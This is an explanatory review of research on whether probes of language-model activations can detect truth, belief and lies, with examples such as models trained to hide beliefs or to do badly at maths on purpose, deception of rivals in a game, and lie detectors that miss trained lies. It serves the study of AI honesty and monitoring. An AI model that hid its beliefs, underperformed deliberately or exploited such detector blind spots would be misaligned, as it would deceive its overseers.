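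A larger problem is that the prompt states the bit, so the better probe may just be detecting a copy of it. In another version of the game, the model had to work the bit out by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a probe fitted on both kinds of trial stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the probe wasn't detecting a copied word. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, and three attempts to train one to do so with rewards failed. All the main results come from one game with one-letter answers, so applying them to longer and more natural deception is an extrapolation.

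### Two perfect probes that disagree

The clearest warning about agreement comes from a simpler version of the game, without the letter code. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about how to answer rivals. He fitted one probe on ally trials under the default wording and kept it fixed. For each of the other 14 wordings, he fitted a new probe on that wording's ally trials and compared it with the fixed probe on the same rival trials. AUROC for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 for the new probes and from 0.875 to 1.000 for the fixed probe.

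For one wording, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so a researcher with only ally trials would have seen them agree perfectly. On the rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986, and they ranked the answers in nearly opposite orders.

The model's behaviour would not have revealed the problem either. Under two of the wordings, it answered rivals falsely at almost the same rate, 80.3 and 80.5 per cent, but the new probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Keeping one probe fixed doesn't always solve this. A probe fitted on prompts that stated the bit scored as low as 0.282 when a model had to work the bit out, although a newly fitted probe reached 1.000 there. Jayabahu's records of the examples behind the saved probes are incomplete, which makes these comparisons harder to check.

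Labels can also be partly aliased. Some lie detectors are probes fitted to distinguish prompts that ask for honesty from prompts that ask for deception. Their label is the instruction, but their users care about whether the answer is false. If a model answers falsely at rate h under the honest instruction and d under the deceptive one, and each instruction appears equally often, the two labels match at a rate of

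½[(1 − h) + d]

A perfectly obedient model has h = 0 and d = 1, so the labels always match. For Llama-3.1-8B, with h = 0.118 and d = 0.688, they matched in 78.5 per cent of trials. Only the remaining trials could show whether a probe follows the instruction or the false answer. Jayabahu used such trials to test probes on Gemma-2-9B, each fitted without one of five instruction wordings. Only two wordings produced enough of these trials for a test. At the final layer, one of the two probes tested ranked false answers above true ones with an AUROC of 0.607, and the other scored 0.080.

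### Labels that match what people believe

A probe meant to work on the letters would be trained on questions that people can answer, which play the same role as the ally trials. People supply the labels for these questions, so "true" coincides with "what informed people believe", and training on either property would produce the same probe. On a set of letters that scholars had all attributed wrongly, the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for scholarly opinion would sum to one, as the AUROCs for truth and the prescribed answer did.

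In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expect truth probes, including their own, to capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief, because language models learn largely by imitating human writing. They say it is unclear how such probes would perform on systems that know more than people do.

The obvious remedy is to include questions that people get wrong. Jayabahu treats 25 cases in which two labels differ as the minimum for a useful test. If truth and popular belief match on 95 per cent of questions, it takes about 500 questions to find 25 such cases, and at 99 per cent it takes about 2,500. Collections of common misconceptions make these cases easier to find. But because experts supply the correct answers, these collections separate truth only from popular belief and not from expert belief, which is the more worrying alternative for the letters.

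Testing probes on past beliefs that were later corrected can partly address this problem. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that a probe separating what people of an era believed from what was false for them points almost at right angles to a truth probe. This is evidence that the truth probe doesn't simply measure whether somebody once accepted a claim. It is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't measure present-day opinion, because present-day opinion agrees with the truth about most corrected errors. The paper also notes that its truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

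### Whether truth probes find a common direction

If many properties fit the labels equally well, we might expect probes trained in different ways to track different properties. Finding the same direction each time would be evidence against at least some of those candidates.

In an early critique, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that a neural-network probe Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on ordinary statements failed on negated versions of those statements. They also gave conceptual reasons to doubt that such probes measure what a model believes.

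Aliasing could easily produce the failure with negation. Statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" are true exactly when the city and country belong together. Negation reverses this, so "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though Paris and France belong together. A probe that had learned to match cities with countries would rank the first kind of statement perfectly and the second kind backwards.

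Bao and colleagues suspected that the fault lay in the models and not in the probes. They fitted four types of probe on plain statements about six topics, including cities and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negations. They used eight Llama models and counted a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5:

| Model | Topics on which probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 of 6 |
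| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the four types of probe performed almost equally well. The same types of probe scored 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B but between 0.50 and 0.58 on a copy with random weights, so the probes had not created the pattern by themselves. Probes fitted on simple statements also did better than chance on expert multiple-choice questions and trivia. On the trivia, 55 per cent of all the model's sampled answers were correct, compared with 64 per cent of the answers that a probe classified as true.

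These results suggest a common direction in capable models, but an AUROC just above 0.5 is a weak criterion for success. The agreement among the four types of probe is also weak evidence, since they used the same labels and activations. Testing probes on negated statements can't separate truth from accepted belief. People who believe that Paris is in France also reject the statement that it isn't, so a probe that tracked their beliefs would pass the test.

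In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a separate probe at every layer and found that performance on negated statements depended heavily on the layer. Their main model was the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Probes fitted on plain statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards, but from layer 4 to layer 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. This problem was gone by the middle layers, and in later layers the probes' directions became similar to one another.

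At layer 12, which lies in the transition, a direction that reverses under negation and one that doesn't each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. Bao and colleagues probed that model at about the same depth, so some of the failures they attributed to limited capability might not have appeared a few layers later. Both findings are compatible with a stable direction in the later layers, at least for simple facts.

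How well a probe transfers also depends on the kind of question. Poulis and colleagues built nine tasks, ranging from single facts about cities to counting cities in a list and checking sums with up to three operations. At layer 25, a probe fitted on single-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest tasks about cities, although sums and cities share little vocabulary. But probes transferred poorly to tasks with more steps. A probe fitted on statements that counted two cities scored 0.57 on statements that counted five, while a probe fitted on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the answers that the first probe's direction did not capture.

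Statements in the harder tasks were also longer, which could explain part of the drop. The result still matters for the medieval letters, because attributing them depends on combining many clues. A probe that works on statements about the locations of cities might miss any judgement the model had made about the scribes.

### The wording of the prompt

Poulis and colleagues also compared probes fitted on plain statements with probes fitted on statements that followed the question "Is the following correct?" They measured how similar two probes' directions were by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the simplest facts, the probes fitted with and without the question pointed almost at right angles, but probes fitted with different wordings of such a question were closely aligned.

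Probes can give the same answers even when their directions are at right angles. Suppose every true statement has the values (2, 2) along two perpendicular directions and every false one has (−2, −2). A probe that reads the first value will always agree with a probe that reads the second, although the cosine between their directions is 0. Schouten and Bloem point out that a single feature can also have two legitimate directions. One best separates statements by their value of the feature, and the other is the direction in which the activations must move for the model to treat a statement as having the opposite value. The two directions coincide only if the feature is uncorrelated with others.

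The accuracy of the transferred probes is better evidence than the cosines. When Poulis and colleagues applied probes fitted on plain statements to prompts that contained the question, performance fell sharply at some layers for single facts and stayed well below its original level for the counting tasks. It fell less for the arithmetic probes. Their four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, whereas Bao and colleagues found the most consistent directions in a model with 70 billion. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a more favourable result, in which a probe fitted on plain text almost reached the ceiling of about 0.98 for statements in a chat format.

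Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied the effect of wording more systematically, but for directions meant to show whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Each direction is the average of the activations for prompts that announce a test minus the average for prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, wrapped them around identical task texts, and combined them into 36 directions for each of ten models.

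Two directions built from the same pair of wordings, on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Repeating the procedure on new tasks with the same wordings would therefore give an almost perfect replication but show very little about the effect of the wording. Differences between four models from one family accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variation in the scores, but four models is a very small sample.

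The standard test set for these probes also had an aliasing problem. A classifier that only counted words could separate its two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, because nearly all the "test" items were multiple-choice questions and the items in the other group were ordinary requests. Researchers also build truth directions by subtracting averages, so these directions could have the same weakness, but Noël did not measure any. The experiments by Poulis and colleagues are more direct evidence that wording affects truth probes.

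### What agreement with contrast-consistent search adds

Contrast-consistent search doesn't fit its probe to human labels, so its agreement with a supervised probe looks like a way out of aliasing. Fry and colleagues measured how similar the two methods' directions were on older models, averaging over five datasets:

| Model | Cosine, supervised probe and CCS | Cosine, repeated CCS runs | Cosine, PCA and CCS | CCS accuracy |
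|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA, decoder | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 83% |
| DeBERTa | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 77% |
| UnifiedQA, encoder | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 69% |
| GPT-Neo | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 55% |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 71% |

UnifiedQA's encoder reads the question, and its decoder writes the answer. Random directions had an average cosine of 0.02 with CCS, so the supervised and label-free directions were related, though far from identical. They were closest where CCS was most accurate, as we would expect if both methods found truth when CCS worked. However, four rows are weak evidence for a pattern, and the accuracy figures depend on labels that may themselves fail to distinguish truth from another property.

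The cosines are also weak evidence of how often the methods gave the same answer. PCA's direction was even less similar to that of CCS, yet Farquhar and colleagues had found that those two methods agreed on more answers than they would have if their errors were independent. Fry and colleagues left comparing the answers to future work. CCS had an average accuracy of 71 per cent and the supervised probe 87 per cent, so they could have agreed on anywhere from 58 to 84 per cent of the questions.

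Agreement between the two methods would still be informative, because each can rule out some properties that the other leaves open:

| Property that a probe might follow | Ruled out by the labels? | Ruled out by the contrast pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| A random last word, such as "Banana" | Yes | No |
| Whether a city and a country belong together | Not if all the labelled statements are affirmative | Yes, if each pair is a statement and its negation |
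| What informed people believe | Not if they are right about every labelled question | No |

The city and the country belong together equally well in both halves of a pair, so a probe that tracked this match would give both halves the same score and violate the consistency requirement. A probe that tracked accepted belief would meet the requirement, as it would pass the tests with negated statements.

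CCS favours directions along which the activations vary a lot. Supervised probes tend to do the same, because their training usually penalises large weights and a direction with large variation can separate the labels with small ones. This makes the two methods more likely to share an error when choosing among the remaining properties. If accepted opinion about the letters caused more variation in the activations than the model's own judgement did, both methods would tend to find the opinion.

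Burns and colleagues fitted both methods on the same prompts and layers, which gives the methods another shared source of error. If much of a probe's direction comes from the wording of its prompts, a supervised probe and a CCS probe fitted on the same prompts will share that part of their direction, whether or not it is related to truth. The researcher would learn more by fitting CCS on differently worded questions and checking whether the two probes still agree about the letters.

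## Comparing probes with what the model says

The researcher's probe and the model's own answers matched on 90 of the 100 letters. If she wants to learn what the model knows but doesn't state, those 90 matches add nothing to the model's answers. Only the other ten could reveal hidden knowledge. On each of those, the model may have information that its answer doesn't reflect, or the probe may be wrong, and she has no labels to check which is true.

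The 90 matches don't establish that she should trust the probe on the other ten letters, because a probe that only predicted the model's next word could also match it 90 times. The ten mismatches would then be prediction errors. A hundred matches would be just as hard to interpret. They would be good evidence that the model answers sincerely if she already knew that the probe worked, or good evidence for the probe if she already knew that the model was sincere, but they can't establish both.

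Labels would settle each mismatch, but accuracy figures settle much less. Let b be the share of questions that only the probe gets right, and c the share that only the model gets right. Their accuracies then differ by

a₁ − a₂ = b − c

A probe that is two percentage points more accurate than the model might disagree with it on 2 per cent of questions and be right every time, as we would expect if the probe had found hidden knowledge. Or it might disagree on 30 per cent of all questions, being right on 16 per cent and wrong on 14 per cent, which would look more like two imperfect methods making different mistakes.

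### Prompts that begin with wrong answers

Burns and colleagues tried to cause disagreements. A model trained to imitate text should tend to follow a run of wrong answers with another wrong answer, even if it has the right one internally. They put a list of incorrectly answered questions before each prompt. This made little difference to most of their models, but it lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers by 9.5 points.

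CCS held up when it read UnifiedQA's encoder, but not when it read the answer-writing decoder:

| Method | Usual prompt | Prompt with wrong answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural answers, calibrated | 80.4% | 70.9% |
| CCS on the encoder | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| CCS on the decoder | 81.0% | 73.5% |

With the wrong answers in place, CCS on the encoder was 12.9 percentage points more accurate than the model's answers, so the two must have disagreed on at least 12.9 per cent of questions. This is good evidence that a probe can recover information that doesn't reach the output.

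However, a researcher who had probed only the decoder would have seen the probe and the model's answers get worse together, and might have concluded that the wrong answers in the prompt had changed what the model knew. She couldn't have spotted the problem from the results with the usual prompt, because the encoder and decoder CCS probes were then about one point apart in accuracy. Burns and colleagues used the encoder because CCS generally had a lower loss there, but a low loss doesn't guarantee that CCS has found truth.

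It is also unclear why the answers got worse. In a footnote, Burns and colleagues report that UnifiedQA behaved similarly when the listed answers were correct. A model that imitates its context should not do worse after correct answers. They suggest that the list may have lowered accuracy because it made the prompts unlike those the model was trained on. If so, the decoder was making poorer use of the information in the encoder, rather than withholding correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that CCS can stay accurate despite one kind of disturbance, but not that it would work on a model that lies. Burns and colleagues didn't test it on lying models because they knew of no suitable evaluation.

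The researchers had two other reasons for thinking that CCS does more than predict the output. On T5 and UnifiedQA, it worked better in the middle layers than in the last one, where the coming answer should be easiest to read. When they arranged the prompts so that the output carried little information, CCS still worked on models that fill in missing words.

### Sorting the mismatches

Some researchers have compared mismatches between probes and answers to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often that description fits. They fitted supervised linear probes to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are now old models, and used three sets of questions. For each question, they recorded the probability that the probe and the model each gave to the correct answer. They then sorted the questions into a grid, with boundaries at one third and two thirds:

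| | Model confidently wrong | Model uncertain | Model confidently right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

Heterogeneity means that each method does better on some of the questions. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they do not claim that these models intend to mislead anyone.

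Filling in the grid requires labels for the correct answers. If every label were reversed, every case of "deception" would become a probe error, and every case of model confabulation would become heterogeneity. Without labels, a researcher can see only how confident each method is and whether the two give opposite answers.

The accuracies were:

| Questions | Model | Behavioural answers | Probe | Both combined |
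|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-no questions from web searches) | GPT2-XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | GPT2-XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | GPT2-XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely disagreed with confidence. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many probe errors. The models' answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, so the prompt may have been bad. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt template for each experiment and thought better wording would probably change the pattern, especially on CREAK.

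Much of the probes' advantage came from more realistic probabilities. When a probe gave an answer a probability of 70 per cent, it was right about 70 per cent of the time, whereas the models' own probabilities matched their accuracy poorly on BoolQ and CREAK. The probes had also learned from labelled examples that the models had not seen, so Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs. It then beat the original probe on two of the three sets, by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe kept a lead of 1.7 points on BoolQ.

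The last column of the table gives the results for a weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, with weights chosen on 500 labelled examples. Combining the methods helped in four of the six cases, and most on SciQ. The model's answers must therefore contain some information that the probe misses, so the probe's output can't be treated as a complete record of the model's knowledge.

The researcher with the letters could borrow from this without any labels by checking how confident her probe is on the ten mismatched letters. Suppose its score lies between one third and two thirds on eight of them. Those eight give her little reason to suspect hidden knowledge. The other two, where the probe confidently contradicts the model, deserve a closer look, but they could be either "deception" or probe error.

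### Facts that researchers have implanted

One way to learn more about a mismatch is to test the same belief by several routes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts and then tested whether it believed them. Their 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to blatant errors, such as a law of gravity with an inverse cube in place of an inverse square. They tried three ways of implanting each fact:

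- telling the model in a system prompt (the opening instructions that a user doesn't normally see), using the most effective of 20 persuasive versions
- directly editing the model's weights
- training the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the fact were true

They then looked for three signs of belief. First, they checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and should estimate higher maintenance costs for bakeries. Second, they checked whether the belief survived a challenge, for instance when a second model argued against it over four turns. Third, they used linear probes to compare the model's activations for the implanted fact with those for facts it had learned normally.

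Direct editing did badly on every test. Prompting and training on documents seemed about equally effective in related tasks, where both led the model to use most of the facts, but they differed on the other two tests. When challenged, prompted models often gave up the fact, while trained models usually kept asserting it. In the probe results, prompted facts looked different from genuine knowledge, whereas facts from training often looked similar. Even after training, though, models tended to give up blatant falsehoods when challenged, and probes could distinguish those falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

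Here the agreement between probes and behaviour is stronger evidence than a match on a list of questions would be. The two kinds of test agreed on one result for prompting, a different result for training, and an exception for blatant falsehoods. A probe that only predicted the model's next answer would have had trouble telling a prompted model from a trained one, since both gave the false answer when asked normally.

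Slocum and colleagues had no label for belief itself, and the models' behaviour was sometimes inconsistent. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A probe could match only one of these responses. The judges also skipped replies that didn't clearly favour either version of a fact, so the published rates exclude those replies.

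Training can also make agreement between behaviour and activations harder to interpret. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and then tested it on new facts. A reply counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, 9 per cent of the original model's replies counted as belief, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

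As an internal check, they used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words those activations make more likely. They counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact, but in the trained model they were about as rare as for true facts. The lens results therefore agreed with the model's behaviour. But when challenged, the model gave up such facts more readily than models trained on a single fact. The word counts also fell for false statements outside the marked part of the prompt. The training may therefore have weakened the signal that the lens picks up, as well as changing what the model treats as true.

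Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, and the measured rate of belief rose further on most tests. They warn that this training makes the measure harder to trust, because it directly rewarded the behaviour they were using as evidence of belief.

### Verifying a belief before testing for lies

A lie, on a common definition, is a false statement by someone who believes it to be false. Testing a lie detector therefore requires models known to believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that earlier tests often lacked such models. A model trained to say that the sky is green might still believe that it is blue, might have come to believe that it is green, or might have learned the phrase as a reflex. They reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something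 and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding, so a probe that classified one of them as honest may have been right.

They then trained 13 models of their own, starting from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. One type assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The model writes out its reasoning before replying, and the researchers kept only training examples whose reasoning clearly contained the hidden belief.

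The reasoning could have been learned text with no real influence on the model, so they also set tasks that depended on the belief indirectly, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models based on the older Qwen version acted on their trained assumption in 60 per cent of these tasks, and those based on the newer version did so in 78 per cent. Models trained to do badly on mathematics reasoned about doing so in 94 per cent of new mathematics questions.

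Cooney and colleagues tested three detectors that don't read the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly passed, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | What it uses | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
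| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" for 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

All three did well when a prompt told the model to lie. Across 31 models, every kind of detector tended to do better on more capable models. All three did much worse on lies the model was trained to tell, but apparently for different reasons. When the researchers produced the hidden belief about gender with a prompt instead of training, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already performed close to chance. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, so training seems to have caused its decline.

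The Apollo probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, but its threshold was wrong because the researchers had set it using ordinary conversations. Two detectors with this fault could agree on nearly every reply and still miss most of the lies.

A fourth detector, a separate language model that read the reasoning as well as the reply, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But Cooney and colleagues had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs, so they had selected lies that this detector was likely to catch. They describe the general problem as circular, because showing that a model secretly believes something already requires a way of detecting the lie. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on lies that some other method can find. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other ways of auditing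 it.

### Probes and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used the model's ordinary answers to define its belief. They asked each question five times with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", allowing the wording to vary at random, and called a consistent answer the model's default belief. They dropped questions on which that answer was factually wrong, so default belief and truth are perfectly aliased in their data.

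Next, they instructed three models to play one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 replies, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the characters, and tested eight earlier probes on these replies. A good probe would rank the assistant's true answers above the characters' false ones.

Most of the probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false answer followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers removed this clue by putting both true and false answers after the character's prompt.

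In another test, they set truth against obedience. The model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, 13, appeared in round brackets, and a wrong answer, 11, appeared in square ones. These are the results for some of the probes:

| What the researchers fitted the probe to | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false replies to identical prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
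| Simple facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, using PCA | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, using labels | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first five probes appear to confirm one another independently when the prompts are separate, but two of them score below chance when the prompt is the same. In the last test, all five consistently rank the false answer above the true one. The probe fitted to replies to identical prompts ranks only 3.2 per cent of pairs of true and false answers correctly, and the PCA probe only 6.9 per cent. These two probes must therefore make the same error on at least 89.9 per cent of pairs, although they come from different research groups and were trained on different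 kinds of data.

The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Some of its training prompts told the model to answer wrongly, so following instructions no longer went together with telling the truth. As they acknowledge, its perfect score in the test of obedience is unsurprising, because they designed the training data with such tests in mind. Its 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, because it wasn't trained on any of them. Probes can probably still pick up other properties instead of truth. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was almost perfect in the test of obedience and two similar tests, but scored only 0.171 on the characters when both answers followed the same prompt.

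*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* compares probes with behaviour in models that play historical figures. For each figure, the researchers wrote false claims that people of the time believed, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible ether. They put a claim in the model's mouth, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it stood by the claim. They also checked whether it reasoned from the claim in other questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, three kinds of training gave:

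| Training | Shift in the truth probe's score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, which also trains on the character's reflections about itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful training that causes wider misbehaviour | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe's scale is set so that false statements score 0 on average and true statements score 1. Models trained only on examples spoke fluently in character but usually retracted the claim when challenged, often while still in character. Their probe scores hardly changed, so both measures indicate that this role-play was shallow.

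They agree less well in the other rows. Open Character Training made the model defend its claims slightly more often than the harmful training did, but moved the probe less than half as far. The comparison is loose because the harmful training involved different claims, and the probe figure for that training covers only statements about historical atrocities, while the other two cover a wider range.

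The paper also compares individual statements. Models playing historical figures defended statements with low probe scores about 7 per cent of the time and those with high scores 27 per cent of the time. The correlation was 0.21, so probe scores explain only about 4 per cent of the variation in whether a model defends a claim. The probe score and the model's behaviour could both depend on how plausible a claim sounds, although the relationship remained when the researchers instead used how much training had changed each statement's score. They argue that probes and behaviour can each mislead but are more informative together. The result supports this, but the correlation is far too weak to settle a disagreement about any one letter.

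Probes can also fail together when they depend on the same sign of dishonesty. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) found that, in small models, probes meant to detect inner conflict all tended to miss a model that treated its harmful behaviour as justified. Adding more probes of that kind won't help if there is no conflict to detect.

### When the prompt changes the belief

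All these comparisons need a standard for what the model believes, usually its answer under neutral conditions. If the model gives a different answer after a prompt that encourages lying, the researcher labels the new answer a lie. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) object in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the prompt may have changed what the model believes.

In their main example, they told Google's model Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it then claimed to be Qwen. By the usual standard this is a lie, because Gemini gives its real name under neutral conditions. But they found it very hard to make the model drop the claim without strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak (a prompt meant to override a model's training). They concluded that the system prompt had probably changed what the model believed about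 its identity. If so, a probe that classified its answer as honest would be right.

Other prompts had a much less lasting effect. MASK, a widely used test of honesty, includes elaborate scenarios in which the model plays a role such as a secret service agent. When Smith and colleagues then told Gemini it could stop role-playing and asked about its identity, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini. The four models they tested also rated the MASK prompts as much less plausible than the prompts about being Qwen. Models may therefore be more likely to accept plausible prompts as true.

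Gemini might instead have been following its system prompt unusually closely. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because the wording "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. This supports their view but doesn't prove it, since an instruction to pretend also makes it easier for a model to stop pretending when asked. Slocum and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about prompting, but they tested claims that the model often had reason to reject. A model has less basis for rejecting a claim about which company built it, so both results could be right.

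A wrong answer can also have a simpler explanation than a lie or a changed belief. Smith and colleagues examined a multiple-choice test in which the prompt warned that a correct answer would help someone do harm, and asked for a single letter. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that this was deliberate. The wrong letter seems to have been a compromise between refusing and following the format. A researcher who recorded only the letter would have labelled the answer deceptive.

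The objection affects how we should interpret the role-play experiments. If the instruction to be a flat-earther changes what the model believes for the rest of the conversation, a probe whose output matches the flat-earther's claims is correctly detecting the model's current belief. Von Klinski and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, arguing that users see the same false statement either way. That standard is sensible for protecting users, but under it a low score doesn't prove that a probe failed to detect what the model currently believes. The test with brackets is clearer, because it involves no character whose beliefs the model could have adopted.

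The same ambiguity arises when the archivist's opinion appears in the prompt. A probe that follows her opinion could be picking up an irrelevant feature, or it could be correctly detecting that the model now accepts her opinion because it takes her to be an expert. Either way, the historians would learn only what the archivist thinks, which doesn't establish who wrote the letters.

Smith and colleagues still think that in many cases, questioning a model is enough to establish what it believes in a given context, as long as its answers stay the same across rewordings. They also recommend changing details of the situation to see whether the model's behaviour changes as it would if the model held the supposed belief. The researcher could ask about each pair of letters in several wordings, with and without the archivist's opinion. She could also ask for a short biography of the writer of the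 first letter and see whether the model uses details found only in the second.

If the model's answers changed with the wording of the question, a researcher would have no stable belief to compare with her probe. If they stayed the same, a belief would be one good explanation, but a model keeping up a lie would also answer consistently. Smith and colleagues point out that in this case she would have to rely on the model's behaviour in other contexts, which means assuming that the belief carries over. She could also try steering, to check whether the model uses what her probe reads.

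## What a steering result adds to a probe

The researcher's probe score might match the model's answers about the letters well even though the model computes those answers from something else. Similarly, a thermometer outside a window can predict how many people in the street are wearing coats, but warming the thermometer won't make anyone take a coat off. Steering tests for this possibility by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change.

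In symbols, she replaces the activations h at a chosen layer and word with

h + αd

where d is her probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the size of the push. Any change in the probability of "yes" is then due to the push, because nothing else differs between the two runs.

The probe's own score can't serve as the outcome. It depends on h · d, and (h + αd) · d equals h · d + α, so a positive α always raises the score, even if no later layer uses d.

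Steering results also depend on the size of the push. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the activations they steered had a length of about 10 in a Llama model, 40 in a Qwen model and 40,000 in a Gemma model. A push of length 5 would be large for the Llama model and negligible for the Gemma model. A strong push in any direction also disrupts the model's general behavior. They therefore compared directions using pushes that had the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences.

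Successful steering shows that the direction affects the model's answer, which accurate decoding alone can't show. But it doesn't show that the direction means "true". A direction that stood for "the archivist thinks so", or for "yes", could have the same effect. The direction usually comes from the probe being tested, so if the probe picks up something other than truth, the direction does too. Researchers then judge the result by correct labels or the model's answers, which they have often already used to assess the probe. The letters have no labels, so the researcher could only observe that steering made "yes" more likely.

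### Early comparisons of directions

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention, a way to steer a model towards truthful answers as it generates text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) explains that the method fits a logistic regression probe to each attention head, a component that moves information between words. It then adds a direction to the outputs of the heads whose probes are most accurate on validation data.

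Li's group compared three steering directions: the weights of a logistic regression probe, a CCS direction, and the mean difference, which runs from the average activations of false statements to the average activations of true ones. Steering with the mean difference worked best by a wide margin. The group had used accurate probes to help find where to intervene, but the probes' weights were not the best direction to add there.

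Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark also used the mean difference as a probe in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024). It classified statements less accurately than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and about as accurately on the versions with 13 and 70 billion. But it had the largest causal effect of the directions they tried, which again included CCS. So two probes can be equally accurate and still differ in how much steering with them changes the model's answers.

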